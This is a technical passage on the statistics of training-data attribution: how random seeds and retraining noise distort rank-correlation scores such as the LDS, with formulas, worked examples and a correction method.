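Averaging over queries can by itself make scores much more stable across seeds. Suppose a task's scores for a single dataset have a correlation of 0.2 between seeds, all 22 datasets share the same underlying ranking, and the noise is independent for each dataset. Averaging the scores over the 22 datasets then raises the correlation to 0.85. Real datasets won't share one ranking exactly, but the example shows that an overall ranking can be stable even when explanations of single predictions are very unstable.

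The repeated scores also came from "seed and checkpoint variants". Two checkpoints from one training run share an initialisation and most of their history, so they should agree better than two separate runs. Bouadi and colleagues don't report results for the two separately, so 0.85 may overstate the agreement between seeds.

The effect of the seed also depends on which score is used. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), rankings of film-review sentences by self-influence had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between three seeds. Self-influence depends heavily on the length of an example's own gradient, and unusual or mislabelled sentences probably have long gradients whatever the seed. A sentence's influence on other sentences may be less stable.

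### How retraining noise lowers the LDS

Chance in training also affects tests of attribution methods, because the retrained models used to compute the LDS give different outputs with different seeds. In a paper from November 2026, Vary and colleagues work out how much this lowers the measured correlation.

Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance between subsets of the expected output, averaged over all possible seeds, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance between seeds on the same subset. Averaging $R$ seeds per subset leaves noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. If this noise is independent of the attribution scores, it adds to the variance of the measured outputs but not to their covariance with the predictions. The correlation therefore shrinks to

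$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}},\qquad \nu=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

The formula is exact for the ordinary linear correlation, and Vary and colleagues convert the result to a rank correlation, which differed by at most about 0.02 in their tests. The table shows what a true correlation of 0.50 would look like with the median noise ratio they measured in each setting:

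| Setting | Noise ratio $\nu$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| BERT, QNLI (question–answer pairs) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Retraining on more subsets doesn't remove this bias. With one seed per subset, an attribution method that is equally accurate on images and text could still appear about half as accurate on images. Comparisons between subset sizes have the same problem. If models trained on smaller subsets vary more between seeds, the LDS can fall even though the attributions are just as good.

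The noise ratio may be higher on CIFAR-10 because those networks started from random parameters, while the two language models started from a fixed pretrained model. This would fit the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that initialisation causes more variation than batch order.

The CIFAR-10 ratio also suggests why leave-one-out effects are so hard to measure. Suppose each of 50,000 images changes the output by the same amount $w$, half of them upwards and half downwards, and the effects add up. The variance between random halves is then $50{,}000\,w^2/4=12{,}500\,w^2$, so a noise ratio of 3.43 implies a standard deviation between seeds of about $207w$. Estimating one image's effect with a standard error half the size of the effect would take about 340,000 independent runs with the image and as many without it. Influential images need far fewer runs, and using the same seeds with and without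 the image can reduce the number further.

Vary and colleagues correct the LDS by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Training at least two seeds on each subset gives the variance within subsets, $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and the variance of the subset averages, $\hat\sigma_{\bar f}^2$. The variance due to the subsets themselves is then

$$\hat\sigma_F^2=\hat\sigma_{\bar f}^2-\frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

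On CIFAR-10, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.30 with two seeds, and the correction multiplies this by $\sqrt{1+3.43/2}\approx1.65$ to recover 0.50. In the paper's tests, the corrected estimate from two seeds had much less bias than an uncorrected average over 20. Two seeds per subset also reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrained models. The advantage grows as more precision is needed, because halving the error takes about four times as many models with the correction and, by the paper's bound, eight times as many with ordinary averaging.

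Using few subsets causes a separate bias, because a rank correlation computed from a small sample tends to be too close to zero. If the true rank correlation is 0.48 and the data are Gaussian, four subsets give an average of about 0.39. After correcting for this, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32. With four subsets, the relative error was 3.2%, but this was an average over 2,000 queries, and they trained 40 models on each subset.

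The attribution scores are also noisy, because they too come from networks trained with random seeds. If $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in one network's predictions, averaging over $E$ networks gives an LDS proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$. With $c=3$, going from one network to ten would raise the LDS from 0.20 to 0.35 without any improvement in the method. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large ensemble from two of its members.

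### Separating the seed from the sample

The smallest experiment that separates the effect of the training seed on influence scores from the effect of the curvature sample uses two trained networks. A researcher trains both on the full data with different seeds, draws two curvature samples of the same size, and scores the same candidates with each combination of network and sample. This gives four lists of scores for each query, and any two lists differ in the network, the curvature sample, or both.

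Suppose each list is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all lists, one specific to the network, one specific to the sample, and one specific to the combination. Let $c$, $a$, $b$ and $i$ now be their shares of the variance, which add up to 1. The expected correlations are:

| Comparison | Correlation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, different samples | $c+a$ | 0.80 |
| Different networks, same sample | $c+b$ | 0.30 |
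| Different networks and samples | $c$ | 0.25 |

In the example, the network accounts for 0.55 of the variance, the sample for 0.05 and their combination for 0.15. Changing only the sample lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80, changing only the network lowers it to 0.30, and changing both lowers it to 0.25. A researcher who changed both at once might blame the sample for a drop that comes mostly from the network. A larger curvature sample would therefore do little to improve agreement between networks.

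Two networks give only a rough estimate of these shares. Adding queries helps only partly, because they all depend on the same two training runs. Five networks would give ten pairs and a much better idea of how much the result depends on the choice of seeds.

If researchers draw only one sample of outputs from each model, they can also mistake sampling variation for a difference between seeds. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution in reinforcement learning on three models trained with identical settings except for the seed. A score based on direction seemed to work for two of the three, with values of 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers generated new outputs from the first of those two models, its value fell to 0.53, which was not clearly above chance.

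If the sample is a retraining subset, each combination of subset and seed needs its own network, so the smallest design has two subsets with two seeds each. Suppose the outputs on a query are 1 and 3 for the first subset and 4 and 6 for the second. The variance within each subset is 2, and the variance between the subset averages of 2 and 5 is 4.5. Subtracting half the within-subset variance leaves $4.5-2/2=3.5$ for the variance due to the subset. With one seed per subset, the difference between the two outputs could have been as small as 1 or as large as 5, and we couldn't tell how much of it was noise.

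Two subsets give only a very rough estimate of the variance between subsets. Once each subset has two seeds, adding new subsets is usually a better use of computation than adding a third seed, because two seeds are enough to estimate the training noise and each new subset improves the estimates of both variances.
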